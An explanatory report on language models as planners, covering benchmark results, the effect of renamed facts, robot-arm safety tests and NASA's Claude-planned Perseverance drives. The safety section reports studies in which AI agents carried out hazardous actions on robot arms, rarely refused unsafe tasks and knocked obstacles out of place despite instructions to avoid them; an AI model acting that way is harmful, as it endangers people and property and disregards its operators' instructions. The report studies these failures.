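Most of these faults cause a syntax error or leave the planner without a plan. A forgotten safety condition would do neither, so the models may have had this fault even though it isn't on the list. When Ye and colleagues removed the common-sense check, the planner could still solve the test problems, but the models missed essential parts of the task. Ye and colleagues report that the full loop corrected every failure. But they counted a model as successful if it passed the loop's own two checks, which doesn't establish that the model was right.

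In tests, the system solved 85 of 100 unseen household and block-stacking tasks. Of the failures, 53.4% came from misidentified or misplaced objects, 33.3% from actions or facts missing from the merged model, and 13.3% from misunderstood goals. The object errors gave the planner a wrong initial state, which even a perfect domain model can't prevent. People operated the robot by remote control, so the figures exclude execution errors.

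### When the language model writes the plan

Until recently, language models were poor planners. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 solved none of a set of newly created competition-style tasks, while GPT-5 did about as well as the classical planners used for comparison. A validator checked every plan. The language models' performance fell when the tasks used meaningless names, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still did about as well as the strongest classical planner in the comparison.

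Other tests give lower figures. Jiang and colleagues compared language models that planned directly with their own method, in which a small language model wrote the problem file and a planner solved it:

| Share of problems solved | Package delivery | Air travel | Block stacking with disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, directly | 42.3% | 64.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude 4.6, directly | 56.1% | 97.9% | 60.5% |
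| Small language model with a planner | 78.0% | 99.0% | 87.3% |

Both of the larger models now have successors, so these may no longer be the best scores. But the scores vary so much between domains that a good result in one is weak evidence of a good result in another.

Renaming the facts in a planning problem can make a language model's plans worse, though it doesn't affect a classical planner. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the facts in block-stacking problems without changing anything else. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The language model never declined to answer, so the share of invalid plans rose by the same amount. Warehouse software that uses the name "D7_state" for the fact that a door is open might therefore get worse plans than software that uses "door open".

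### Harmful instructions and careless plans

A valid plan can still be harmful. Most safety tests have measured whether language models refuse dangerous requests. In the 2024 benchmark SafeAgentBench, agents based on language models received hazardous household tasks in a simulator and rejected at most 10% of those described in detail. The agents used GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

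Language models have improved at planning, but in tests on robot arms, current models often didn't refuse unsafe tasks. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, five unsafe tasks involving objects such as a burner, a toaster and a brick. All seven were tested in text and in a simulator, and six were also tested on a real arm. Their refusals in text didn't carry over to robot control. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six of the models on four of these tasks, with 20 trials per model on each task. On three of the four tasks, no model refused more than once in 20 trials.

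*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-6 Astra never refused in 15 hazardous trials on a real robot arm and carried out the harmful action in four. In a separate test that the survey cites, the same model carried out the harmful action in all five tasks, with one trial each. The samples are small, and even a model that refused 18% of such requests would have about a 5% chance of refusing none in 15. The other 11 trials on the arm may have ended without harm only because the model failed to move the arm correctly. If so, a more skilful model would do more harm unless its developers also made it more cautious.

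A warehouse robot will mostly receive harmless requests, and the risk is that it carries them out carelessly. Fewer tests cover this risk. IS-Bench, a 2025 benchmark with 161 household scenarios, checks whether an agent deals with each hazard at the right point in its plan, just as the warehouse robot has to clear the store before entering. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), IS-Bench found that agents lack safety awareness. Prompting the agents to reason about safety made their plans safer but left more tasks unfinished. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports a similar problem: agents that write code to control robots knocked obstacles out of place in most episodes, despite instructions to avoid them.

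These tests give the language model control without an independent check on its actions. A conventional safeguard, such as a monitor that keeps an arm away from a lit burner, would easily stop some of the hazards.

### Two drives on Mars

NASA's Perseverance rover has driven routes planned by a language model, after those routes went through several checks. Radio signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer the rover directly, so people on Earth normally plan a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the rover followed waypoints chosen by Anthropic's Claude, a model that can interpret images as well as text.

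According to NASA, the model analysed orbital images and data on the ground's slope. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, then generated a continuous path with waypoints. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

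NASA's account doesn't mention people changing the route, but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers made "only minor changes" and gives one example. The rover's drivers divided the route more finely than the model had at a narrow corridor between sand ripples. They had seen the ripples more clearly in ground-level photographs that the model hadn't received. Anthropic has an interest in describing the changes as minor, but the example is useful because sand can trap a rover for good, as it did Spirit in 2009.

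Perseverance can also steer around obstacles between waypoints by itself, so the model's routes didn't have to account for every rock. The two drives can't show how safe those routes would have been without the simulation, the human review and the rover's own navigation. Using a model with these safeguards is still practical, and the engineers expect it to halve the time they spend planning routes, even though they still check the result.
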